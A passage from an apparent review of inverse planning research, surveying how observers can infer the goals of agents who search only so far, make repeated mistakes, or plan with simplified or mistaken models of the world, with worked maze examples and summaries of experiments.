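Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much accuracy is lost when the Boltzmann model is used to infer the rewards of agents with other biases. They simulated agents who were short-sighted, over-optimistic, convinced that they could control chance events, or biased in several other ways. They therefore knew the agents' true reward functions and could compute exactly what an ideal Bayesian observer would infer.

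Observers who assumed Boltzmann noise sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their prior beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted agent could see only the nearer of two rewards and went for it. A Boltzmann agent would be likely to do this only if the nearer reward were not much smaller than the other, so the observer overestimated the nearer reward, the same mistake as in maze B.

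Observers who knew the agent's bias did much better. Almost every kind of bias, at some degree, made the agent's behaviour more informative than optimal behaviour. An optimal agent goes right in both mazes whether it values orange at 7 or at 100, so an observer learns only that orange is worth more than blue. A Boltzmann agent would go right more often the more it preferred orange, so an observer who already knew β could infer the strength of the preference from how often the agent went wrong.

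Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing about their reward function from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead ran off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and otherwise merged into traffic. Watching them gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the reward function.

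Observers who knew the type of an agent's bias but not its exact degree often did better than those who used the Boltzmann model. Even an observer who was wrong about the form of an agent's short-sightedness did better than one who assumed the mistakes were random. This evidence all comes from simulations in which each agent had one known bias. It shows that a roughly correct error model is useful, but not that anyone can find one for real people, who have many biases at once.

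### Letting reliability vary

A smaller change is to keep the noise but let its amount depend on the state. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) does this by replacing the constant β with a function β(s), so an agent can be reliable in some states and erratic in others.

If β can take any value from zero upwards in each kind of maze, the best explanation of the choices in the hundred mazes is still that the agent prefers blue, and that it is perfectly reliable in maze B and random in maze A. But if the observer knows that maze B is harder, and so requires β to be no higher there than in maze A, the best explanation in which the agent prefers orange fits the record nearly 300,000 times better than the best one in which it prefers blue. The observer has to learn which maze is harder from something other than the choices, perhaps from a measure of difficulty like the ones that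 predicted mistakes on knapsack problems.

Even with this repair, blue becomes the better explanation again if fewer than about 23% of the mazes are like A. A β of zero describes an agent who guesses in hard mazes, but the agent in maze B goes left every time.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each judgement that people make about a pair of answers. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the judgement, and β is then

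β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. Earlier methods lowered β for every judgement on a difficult question. Horter and colleagues look at which answer the person chose, so someone who avoids a common trap keeps a high β.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring (giving too much weight to the first piece of information). They constructed the judgements themselves, usually with three biased choices for each correct one. Language models trained with the adjusted β preferred the unbiased answer more often than models trained the standard way, and did not get worse at unrelated tasks.

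This approach relies on a judge who can recognise the mistake. A judge can do this for well-known biases, but when a choice is bad because the best option is too hard to find, the judge may not be able to find it either. The adjustment also only makes the reward function depend less on a suspicious judgement. Chan and colleagues showed that a predictable mistake can be informative, but if β is close to zero, the judgement has almost no effect on the reward function.

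Mistakes may also fade with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the agent applies the Boltzmann formula to its current estimates of the rewards instead of their true values. The total error in these estimates over T steps grows no faster than T^α, with α below 1, so the average error shrinks towards zero. If α is one half, for example, the upper bound on the average error is ten times lower after 10,000 steps than after 100. This model suits an agent who is still learning what it likes, but not one whose search always stops at the same depth, because that agent's estimate for the orange exit in maze B stays at 0 however often it returns.

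*Rational Inverse Reasoning* applies Boltzmann noise twice, to a person's choice of plan and to how well they carry it out. This lets a robot that learns from demonstrations distinguish someone who chose a poor plan from someone who chose a good one but carried it out clumsily. But the noise in the choice of plan still depends on how good the plans are, not on how hard they were to find.

### Mistakes that repeat

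All these versions still treat mistakes as independent of each other once the state and the agent's current estimates are known. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, drop this assumption. In their model, the agent draws a whole policy at random and then keeps to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. They illustrate the difference with a commuter who has three routes to work. Route B is the best, but she has taken route A four days in a row. Under the usual model, with her values known, those four days have no bearing on the fifth, and she will probably take route B. Under theirs, she probably has a policy of taking route A and will do so again.

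They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The standard Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The new model learned each player's habits during a game of less than three minutes and predicted almost as well as a program trained on a large set of recordings from the same kitchens. Simulated partners trained with the new model also cooperated better with an imitation of a human player than partners trained with the standard one.

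The players' goal was known in these experiments. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve inference about unknown goals too, but leave that for later work. Skalse and Abate proved that a model can predict badly and still lead to the right optimal policies, provided the agent's most likely action is always the best one. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore go too far when they argue that nobody can use the standard model to infer the correct reward from behaviour if it cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known.

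Their model does prevent false confidence in the mazes. An agent that has settled on going left in maze B will do so every time, so left turns there after the first give no further evidence of what it prefers. If 70% of mazes are like B, β is 0.5, J is the average value per maze, and the agent always does the same thing in the same kind of maze, the odds that it prefers blue stay at about 2 to 1. Under the standard model, they reached 10³⁴ to 1.

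The observer still favours the wrong conclusion, because the probability of a policy depends only on how much value it loses. If the two kinds of maze are equally common, the policy of going left only in A is exactly as likely as that of going left only in B. An agent that searches three steps ahead could make the second mistake but never the first. The observer has to model the search to know this.

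## Inferring goals from agents who search only so far

An observer watching the agent in the two mazes can allow for its limited search by simulating that search. For each goal the agent might have and each depth it might search to, the observer runs a search of that depth and compares the turn the search selects with the turn the agent took. The model still needs some random noise to cover slips, but the observer no longer has to attribute everything the agent failed to find to noise.

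Suppose the observer knows that the agent values one exit at 10 and the other at 6, and thinks each exit is equally likely to be the favourite. The observer thinks the agent searches to the same depth in both mazes, with every depth from 1 to 6 equally likely. At each choice, the agent has a 10% chance of slipping and going the other way. The agent then goes right in maze A and left in maze B.

| Favourite exit | Search depth | Intended turn in A | Intended turn in B | Probability of right in A and left in B |
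|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 1 | Left | Left | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Orange | 2, 3 or 4 | Right | Left | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Orange | 5 or 6 | Right | Right | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Blue | Any | Left | Left | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

Only an agent who prefers orange and searches two to four steps ahead would make both choices without a slip. Averaging over the six depths gives

P(choices | prefers orange) = (1 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.09) / 6 = 0.45

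P(choices | prefers blue) = (6 × 0.09) / 6 = 0.09

P(prefers orange | choices) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.09) = 5/6

The right turn in maze A alone makes a preference for orange 88% likely, because an agent who prefers blue would go right only by slipping. The left turn in maze B lowers this only to 83%, since an agent who prefers orange may not have searched far enough to find it. Under the Boltzmann model, the two turns cancelled out. From the same hundred mazes that made the Boltzmann observer sure of blue, this observer reaches odds of more than 10²⁸ to 1 in favour of orange.

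Such confidence is only as justified as the observer's assumptions about the search. An observer who is sure that the agent searches five or six steps ahead can't tell from the two turns which exit the agent prefers, because one of the turns would be a mistake in either case.

### Treating the budget as unknown

Jacob and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a general method, the latent inference budget model. An inference budget is the amount of computation an agent spends before acting, and "latent" means that the observer has to infer it from behaviour. If k is the budget, the probability that an agent with reward function R takes action a in state s is

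P(a | s, R) = Σ P(k) × P(a | s, R, k), summed over budgets k

The observer looks for the reward function and the distribution of budgets that together make the recorded actions most probable. A population can share one reward function while each group has its own distribution of budgets, as when chess players all want to win but differ in how far they look ahead. The model draws a new budget for every action, so an agent may search far ahead before one action and very little before the next. Redrawing the budget for each action in the two mazes raises the probability of orange only from 83% to 84%.

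The sum could take a lot of computation if the observer had to run a separate search for every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which build on their earlier work and can return an answer whenever they are stopped. A search to depth 6 passes through depths 1 to 5, so the observer can run it once and record the recommended turn at each depth. If every level takes one unit of work, one search takes 6 units and six separate searches take 21. The reduction is proportionally smaller when each level has more positions than the last. If the first level has two positions and the number doubles at each level, one search to depth 6 visits 126 positions and six separate searches visit 240. In either case, the observer has to repeat the work for every reward function it considers.

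Jacob and colleagues tested the model on three tasks:

| Task | What the budget counts | What the model predicts | Budget model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Steps of look-ahead | Next move | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | Rounds of reasoning about the other player | Colour the speaker meant | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | Same | Same | 82.7% | 83.5% |
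| Chess, players grouped by rating | Positions added to the search | Next move | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The mazes had five exits, and the simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model recovered these depths almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's estimates of β hardly differed between agents. But the Boltzmann model was a weak baseline, since guessing at random among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. The test also favoured the budget model, because the agents used the same search procedure that it assumes. It still made some errors, which Jacob and colleagues suspect came entirely from wrong estimates of how much the agents valued each exit. If so, it inferred the agents' search depths more accurately than their goals.

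In the colour task, two people saw the same three colours, and one described a target so that the other could pick it out. A speaker who would normally call the target "purple" might say "blue" if one of the other colours was also purple. The data covered 46,994 rounds. A model that used only the literal meaning of each description identified the target 83.3% of the time, which left little room for improvement, and inferring budgets did not clearly improve on it. The inferred budgets were still plausible. The model with inferred budgets treated the weakest pairs as purely literal speakers and the stronger ones as a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who considered how the listener would interpret a word.

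For chess, the comparison model was stronger than plain Boltzmann noise. It also searched, but it varied how much the search relied on a first impression of each move instead of how long the search ran. The budget model beat it by a few tenths of a percentage point, whether games were grouped by the player's rating, the opponent's rating or the time allowed. The budgets it inferred rose with all three.

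The mazes and chess games do not show that the method can recover unknown human goals, because the model itself generated the maze data and, in chess, the researchers supplied the goal of winning. In the colour task, the model had to infer what people meant, but the budgets did not clearly help there.

An observer who can infer both an agent's goal and its search budget can use the budget to work out what kind of help the agent needs. Jacob and colleagues suggest giving the agent in the harder maze a hint to go right. An observer who had concluded that the agent preferred blue would help it reach the wrong exit.

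### Planning a little, acting, and planning again

The agent in the mazes makes a single choice, but people often plan a few steps, carry them out and then plan again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model an agent that works this way. It has a goal and a budget, which is the number of situations it will examine before it acts. It tends to examine situations for which

f = cost of getting there + estimated cost from there to the goal

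is low. The probability of examining a situation next is proportional to exp(−f/γ), so a larger γ makes the search more random. When the budget runs out, the agent commits to the route to the last situation it picked, follows that route, and plans again with a new random budget. In the main tests the agent had a 5% chance of losing patience after each situation and stopped the second time this happened, so it examined 38 situations on average.

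To infer the goal, the observer runs an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search:

1. Draw a set of hypotheses, each of which combines a possible goal with a partial plan. The main tests used ten hypotheses per goal.
2. Each time the agent moves, extend only those plans that have run out or that did not foresee the current situation, by simulating the agent's limited search.
3. Multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis.
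4. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the weak ones. The observer can also try out new hypotheses, such as a goal close to where the agent now is, or a plan revised from the point where it stopped matching the agent's path.
5. Add up the weights of the hypotheses that share a goal, and divide by the total weight to get that goal's probability.

The observer therefore never has to compute a complete policy for any goal, whereas the standard method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, computes a Boltzmann policy for every goal in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two methods on four puzzles. They also gave the standard method an unrealistic advantage by supplying in advance the states that the recorded paths would visit. The percentages below show how often each method ranked the true goal first when given three-quarters of a path.

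| Puzzle | Goals | States | Inverse plan search | Standard method | Standard method with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | About 10⁵ | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | About 10⁵ | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | About 10³⁰ | 87% | 5% | 100% |

In the gem and server puzzles, the standard method did no better than guessing because its calculations had not converged after 250,000 updates. Inverse plan search visited about 2,100 states in the gem puzzle and 13,300 in the server puzzle. When the standard method was given advance knowledge, inverse plan search still did better on three of the four puzzles after a quarter of the path, but the standard method did better on all four once the observer had seen most of the path. The main advantage of inverse plan search in these tests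 was therefore that it needed far less computation. Boltzmann noise was often an adequate error model by that later stage.

Many of these paths were optimal, and the researchers generated the others with the same agent model that the algorithm assumes. They also tested the algorithm on paths from five people, whose planning methods they did not know. It ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% in the block puzzle. When simulated agents judged their distance from the goal much more crudely than the algorithm assumed, its accuracy in the block puzzle fell from 87% to 43%, partly because such agents behave almost at random. When agents in the gem puzzle judged distance better than the algorithm assumed, its accuracy rose from 73% to 90%.

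Eight people also guessed the goals behind ten paths in the gem puzzle, where each key opens one door and then disappears. On one path, the agent collects a key, sets off, and turns back for a second key that it needs only for the blue gem. When the agent turned back, both people and inverse plan search switched their guess to blue. The Boltzmann observer, even with advance knowledge, still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because random noise makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own steps. Over all ten paths, people's guesses correlated at 0.89 with inverse plan search and 0.51 with the Boltzmann observer.

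### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Someone who steps out of the front door and immediately turns back for her keys has probably slipped, but if she turns back at the bus stop, she more likely failed to plan ahead. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and adds two further kinds of mistake to the short-sighted planner. At each step, the agent has a small chance of taking an action it did not plan. Its goal may also change temporarily to a similar one, as when someone who wants to spell "pear" stacks the letters P-A-E-R.

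The researchers showed people videos of agents making these mistakes and asked them at intervals which goal was most likely. In one video, an agent uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem. It needed to collect two other keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. People inferred that red was the goal as soon as the first door opened, and so did the new model, although people could see that the plan would fail. The Boltzmann model lowered the probability of red at that moment and favoured yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach.

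The new model's probabilities correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people across 16 videos of the gem puzzle, and at 0.86 with those of 27 people across 16 videos of the block puzzle. Both correlations were higher than those for the Boltzmann model and for versions of the new model with one kind of mistake removed. The Boltzmann model did slightly better on slips in the gem puzzle and also did well on short-sighted plans in the block puzzle, probably because the agents had to undo only one or two actions. Much of the new model's advantage therefore comes from mistakes that take several steps to undo or are irreversible.

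These correlations measure agreement with human observers watching scripted agents. They are evidence of how people interpret mistakes, but little evidence of how accurately the model would infer real people's goals. Observers may not need to fully diagnose a mistake to get the goal right. In the block puzzle, 70% of participants noticed when a mistake had occurred, but they identified slips as slips only 20% of the time.

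### When the list of goals is open

In all these tests the observer chose from a list of at most 20 goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* removed the list. One hundred people watched an agent stack lettered blocks and guessed which English word of three to eight letters it was spelling. Depending on the blocks, there were between 145 and 807 possible words. Simulating a planner for each word takes a lot of computation, yet people guess within seconds.

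The model in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* therefore considers only a few words at a time. It proposes words that would complete what the agent has already stacked, then uses inverse planning to discard those that would make the agent's actions unreasonable. Someone who sees I on top of N and K may think of "pink". If the agent then puts T on top of P, "pink" still fits the stacked letters, but an agent who wanted to spell "pink" would not have covered the P.

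The researchers scored how closely the model's guesses matched people's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The model scored 0.35 when it kept only two hypotheses at a time. Exact inference over all the words scored 0.31, and proposing words without checking them against the agent's actions scored about 0.30. Two halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other, so the model leaves a good deal unexplained. People also kept early guesses such as "atom" and "custom" longer than versions of the model with many hypotheses did.

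Giving the simulated agent a larger planning budget improved the match with people's guesses, but a simple search that spread out evenly matched them slightly better than a more informed one that concentrated on promising moves. The researchers suggest that people may not simulate the details of someone else's search when there are many possible goals.

### How far people look ahead

All these models assume that people search to a limited depth. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measured that depth using a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Its model of a player scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a line, but sometimes overlooks a feature. It searches the most promising continuations first. Fitted to each of 40 people, the model predicted 41% of their moves.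 It also predicted how long people took to move and, in a separate experiment, which squares they looked at, so the evidence that people search does not come from their choices alone.

The best-fitting depth was usually between four and six moves. Among 30 people who played five sessions, it rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their ratings improved by 90 points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Depth also rose when players had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, but they did not play better, apparently because they overlooked more features.

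The absolute numbers are less reliable than these trends. Players reported looking less far ahead than the model estimates, and earlier studies also found smaller depths. The model stops searching at random times and often continues after its decision has settled, whereas people tend to stop once more thinking is unlikely to change their minds. Adding that kind of stopping rule lowers the estimated depth, but van Opheusden and colleagues found that they could not determine the stopping threshold from choices alone. An inference budget estimated from someone's moves therefore depends partly on the search algorithm the observer assumes.

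First-time players seem to look ahead much less. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play unfamiliar board games against each other, one round of each. One model of their play looks one step ahead and scores each move by how much it advances the player's own lines and blocks the opponent's. On average, it gave people's moves about 1.7 times the probability that a model searching about five moves deep gave them, and it explained the moves best in 37 of 41 games. The deeper model also scored positions in a more sophisticated way, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. Later in a game, models that searched deeper explained people's moves about as well as the one-step model.

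How far people search can also depend on what they find along the way. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked people to plan sequences of two to eight moves between six boxes, where each move brought a gain or a loss. People tended to stop considering a sequence once it included a large loss, even if a larger gain came right after it. They did this even when it reduced their earnings. A model that always searches to the end of the sequence matched 77% of their choices, while one that stops early, particularly after large losses, and favors boxes that have paid well before matched 91%.

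An observer could easily mistake this habit for a strong dislike of losses, but a fixed dislike of losses cannot explain why people's choices depended on how many moves they had to plan. With only three moves to plan, people would accept a large loss to reach the gain that followed. When the same three moves, with the same payoffs, came at the end of a five-move sequence, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain. Huys and colleagues also fitted models that allowed for loss aversion, and still found that people cut their searches short.

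If people search further when a problem requires it, an observer should not assume that they search to the same depth on every problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave people 90 puzzles that required tracing a path through all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared the paths of 65 people, up to the first time they backtracked, with those of eight simulated planners that looked from one to eight gems ahead. In each group of puzzles, people's paths best matched those of the planner with the minimum depth needed for a solution. This result is partly guaranteed, because a shallower planner cannot finish the puzzle and so cannot match anyone who does. But people also resembled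 the minimum-depth planner more than the deeper ones.

An agent that always searched as far as each maze required would find the orange exit in both mazes. The observer would then learn nothing from a right turn in A and a left turn in B, just like the observer who was sure of a depth of five or six. However, Eluchans and colleagues showed people all the gems on the screen, so they could see when a plan was incomplete. The agent in maze B finds the blue exit at once and has no such sign that it should keep looking.

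### When the agent searches further than the observer

A limited agent takes less computation to simulate than one that plans without limit, sometimes much less. Eight lettered blocks have about 400,000 possible arrangements, and Alanqary and colleagues note that the Boltzmann model needs a value for every one. To avoid this in their tests, they computed values only for arrangements that appeared in the videos. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers behind inverse plan search, says in MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* that to infer people's goals "you don't need to think further ahead than they do".

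But the observer has to think that far ahead for every goal under consideration. Sequential Inverse Plan Search ran ten hypotheses for each of the 20 goals in the server puzzle, and took over six minutes to set up, then nearly seven seconds per step. Keeping only a few hypotheses reduces the work but may leave out the true goal.

An observer may lack the computing power to simulate a more capable agent. In simulated games, the five-move player in Collins and colleagues' comparison evaluated about 500 times as many positions as the one-step player. An observer with just enough computing power to simulate the one-step player under 500 different goals could simulate the five-move player under only one. People do not seem to attempt to simulate the deeper search. When 314 other participants watched paused games and estimated the next move, the one-step model matched their estimates better than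 the deeper model did.

Suppose an observer who can search only three steps watches an agent that searches six steps and prefers the orange exit. In maze B, every search the observer can simulate results in going left, whichever exit the agent prefers. When the agent goes right, the observer can only treat the turn as a slip and learns nothing from it about the agent's preference.

The observer can still learn from the outcome. Once the agent has walked to the orange exit, the observer knows that a route exists and can see that the agent passed up the blue exit one step away. This inference requires no search, but it works only if the agent reaches the exit. If a plan fails halfway, the observer has to work out where it was leading, which may be impossible if the agent plans much further ahead than the observer.

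## Inferring goals from agents who solve a simplified or mistaken problem

An agent can search as far as it needs to and still miss its best option if its model of the problem is wrong. For example, if an agent plans a route through a building using a map that omits a door, it can find the best route on the map and still take a bad route through the building.

In an example from *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a woman wants coffee and much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through a building she wrongly thinks is locked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. Someone who preferred fast food would have done the same.

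A second observation can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose she always goes to her favourite of the places she thinks she can reach, and the observer also sees her in a neighbourhood where the same bakery chain has a shop on an open street.

| She prefers | Knows that such buildings are unlocked | Bakery in a courtyard | Bakery on an open street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | Bakery | Bakery |
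| Bakery | No | Fast food | Bakery |
| Fast food | Yes | Fast food | Fast food |
| Fast food | No | Fast food | Fast food |

If all four possibilities are equally likely at first, her trip to the fast-food restaurant near the courtyard rules out one of them and makes it two-thirds likely that she prefers fast food. If she then chooses the bakery on the open street, she must prefer the bakery and must not have known about the unlocked building. Watching her repeat the trip near the courtyard would add no information. Telling her about the building would also reveal her preference, because only someone who prefers the bakery would then change her choice.

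The calculation infers her reward function R together with her picture of the world, which Rane and colleagues call a construal and write as T̃:

P(R, T̃ | b) ∝ P(b | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Here b is her behaviour, and we compute the likelihood by simulating an agent who plans as if T̃ were true. The usual method instead assumes she plans with an accurate model of the world.

An observer who does that can go badly wrong. Rane and colleagues compare the policy that an observer would learn by using the agent's picture with the one it would learn by using the real world. The difference in their value is at most

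γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

where γ is the discount per step, R_max is the largest reward, and d is the largest gap between the picture and reality in the probabilities of what an action leads to. If γ is 0.9, R_max is 1, and the agent misjudges one outcome by five percentage points in favour of another, d is 0.1 and the bound is 9. No policy could earn more than 10.

They also tested the method on simulated walkers in three grid mazes. Some blocks had lighter squares that a walker could pass through, but some walkers ignored these. One such walker preferred the pink goal but could see a way to it in only one maze, so it went to the yellow goal in the other two. An observer who assumed it knew every passage became confident it preferred yellow. An observer who also inferred the construal got the preference right, as did 70% of 100 human judges. In the other three cases, 98–99% of the judges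 were right. But the judges had been told that each walker would go to its favourite goal if that seemed reachable, and might not be paying attention to the lighter squares. The experiment therefore shows that people can use such an error model when given one, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

### Choosing what to leave out

The woman near the courtyard lacked a fact, and unlimited time to think would not have supplied it. People also leave out things they can see, because a simpler picture is easier to plan with. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, describe how an agent with limited attention should do this. Their theory, value-guided construal, gives each set c of represented objects the value

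value of c = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan for a world containing only the objects in c, U(π_c) is the utility of following that plan in the real world, and |c| is the number of objects in the set.

Suppose a maze has three obstacles, and the best route to the goal is the one with the fewest steps. The straight route would take 10 steps, but obstacle A blocks it. Going round the left would take 14, but obstacle B blocks that route. Going round the right takes 16 and is clear. Obstacle C is in a far corner.

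| Obstacles represented | Planned route | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Straight | Stuck at A | Very low |
| A | Left | Stuck at B | Very low |
| A and B | Right | Goal in 16 steps | −18 |
| A, B and C | Right | Goal in 16 steps | −19 |

The agent should represent A and B and ignore C. It should represent B even though its final route goes nowhere near it.

Ignoring C does not change the agent's route, but a sensible simplification sometimes leads to a different choice. Suppose an agent can reach an orange exit worth 10 only if it keeps a particular door in mind, and the effort of doing so subtracts 5. The agent does better to ignore the door and take a blue exit worth 6, since the orange exit would leave it with only 5. An observer who assumed that the agent had considered the door would wrongly conclude that it preferred the blue exit to the orange one.

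Ho and colleagues tested the theory by having 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with a different arrangement of seven obstacles. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and gave higher ratings to the obstacles the theory predicted they would represent. In another experiment, 78 people solved mazes in which some obstacles were important for planning but far from the best route, like B. They then said which of two places had contained an obstacle. The theory predicted their accuracy and their confidence.

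People might remember an obstacle because it caught their eye or because they passed it. To check this, the researchers tested two other groups who did not have to plan. One group of 88 looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and another of 80 followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's path. The theory still helped predict what the planners remembered after the researchers controlled for what these groups remembered. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the ones the theory predicted.

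This is good evidence that people plan with only some of what they see and that usefulness affects what they select, but it is weaker evidence that they make the best selection. Ho and colleagues computed their predictions by planning with every possible set of obstacles (128 sets for seven obstacles) and did not suggest that people do this. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that finding the best simplification this way takes more work than planning with everything.

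Chen and colleagues propose that people start with almost nothing in mind and imagine a route to the goal. When the imagined route runs into an obstacle, people add it and plan again, and they gradually forget obstacles that no longer matter. In Chen and colleagues' reanalysis of the earlier experiments, this model was better than value-guided construal at predicting which hidden obstacles people uncovered, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 compared with 0.65 and 0.74. The two theories predicted memory about equally well.

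To distinguish the just-in-time model from value-guided construal, the researchers asked people which of five bins a ball would land in after falling past obstacles. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles that did not affect which bin it landed in, and had only an even chance of hitting others that affected this a lot. People remembered the obstacles that made no difference better. Their memory correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model and at −0.65 with value-guided construal. The task involved predicting an outcome, not choosing a plan, so it does not settle how people simplify when they plan. The answer matters to an observer because under value-guided construal an agent will notice anything important enough to its plan, while under the just-in-time model it may never notice an obstacle, or presumably a shortcut, that lies off the first route it imagines.

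### Working out what a driver ignores

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, use value-guided construal to infer from behaviour what an agent tends to overlook. In their model, a driver picks a set C of objects to represent at the start of a trip and keeps to it. The probability of picking C is

P(C | λ) ∝ exp(value of C + Σ λ_i n_i(C)), summed over kinds of object i

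where n_i(C) is the number of objects of kind i in the set, and λ_i is the driver's bias towards noticing that kind. A driver from a warm place might have a negative λ for ice. The observer cannot see C, so it considers every possible set:

P(b | λ) = Σ P(C | λ) × P(b | C), summed over sets C

It then looks for the biases that make the observed driving most probable. The method has the same form as inferring a search budget, with sets of objects in place of budgets.

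The researchers tested it in a small grid world. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty of its own, but a car on ice has a 40% chance of slipping sideways into something else. In one scene with two patches of ice, a driver who represented everything avoided both. A driver with a λ of −10 for ice drove over one of them, and a driver with a λ of −100 drove over both and risked hitting the parked cars.

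Banerjee and colleagues then simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 trips by each. The method recovered the biases for ice and cones well across a range of values, but did worse for parked cars, where a bias could do the most damage.

The formula explains why. Suppose that a driver who overlooks a cone will certainly hit it and lose 10 points. Representing the cone carries a penalty of 1, so the odds that the driver notices it are about exp(10 − 1 + λ). Drivers with a λ above −9 will probably notice the cone and those with a lower λ will probably miss it, so their driving differs. A driver who overlooks a parked car in the way loses 200 points, 100 for the crash and 100 for not reaching the goal. The odds of noticing the car are about exp(200 − 1 + λ), which is enormous for every λ between −50 and 50. All the drivers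 therefore avoid the car, and the observer cannot tell their biases apart. To learn more, the observer would need scenes in which overlooking a car is less dangerous. If the chance of a crash were only 10%, the expected loss would be 20, and drivers with a λ below −19 would probably overlook the car.

An observer might try to explain the same driving by a different reward function. The researchers recorded 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice, and fitted a standard model in which the driver sees everything. They kept the true rewards but added a bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones, and fitted these along with the discount rate and the amount of random noise. The real driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often. The best-fitting model crossed mainly the first, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A bonus gives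 the driver a reason to seek out ice that a driver who ignores ice would cross only when it was on the way.

None of the reward functions they tried reproduced the driving, but they tried only this small family. A reward function with a separate value for every move in every square would have fitted much better, but we would learn little from it about what the driver wanted.

Finally, the researchers applied the method to ten real road scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, but the 215 drivers under study were again simulated, and each paid attention to only one other vehicle per trip. About 12 minutes of driving from each was enough to recover biases such as a tendency to watch approaching vehicles. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on human drivers. It also assumes that the observer knows the reward function, so it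 infers what drivers overlook but not what they value. Inferring both at once requires something like the calculation for the woman near the courtyard.

### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

People may see every object and still be wrong about how things move. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that a person acts close to optimally under their own beliefs about physics. They first find the beliefs that best explain the person's actions in tasks whose goals are known, then use those beliefs to infer the person's goals in new tasks.

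Watching someone perform one known task is not enough to learn what they believe their actions do. If they do something odd while trying to reach a flag, the observer can always suppose that they expected that action to lead straight to it. With several flags in different places, the same beliefs have to explain the actions aimed at all of them, which rules out most such explanations.

In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of agents with mistaken beliefs, but succeeded when given the beliefs that the new method had learned. Learning the rewards and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

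The researchers also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players often crash. The players' actions best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it does. The researchers then built an assistant that inferred where a player expected each action to take the craft and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less often. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with help and 2.75 without it.

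This does not prove that players had false beliefs about the speed of the game. The assistant also slowed the craft by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a person might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much computation. Teaching the physics would help a player with false beliefs, but not one who cannot calculate fast enough. The assistant could help both kinds of player without distinguishing between them.

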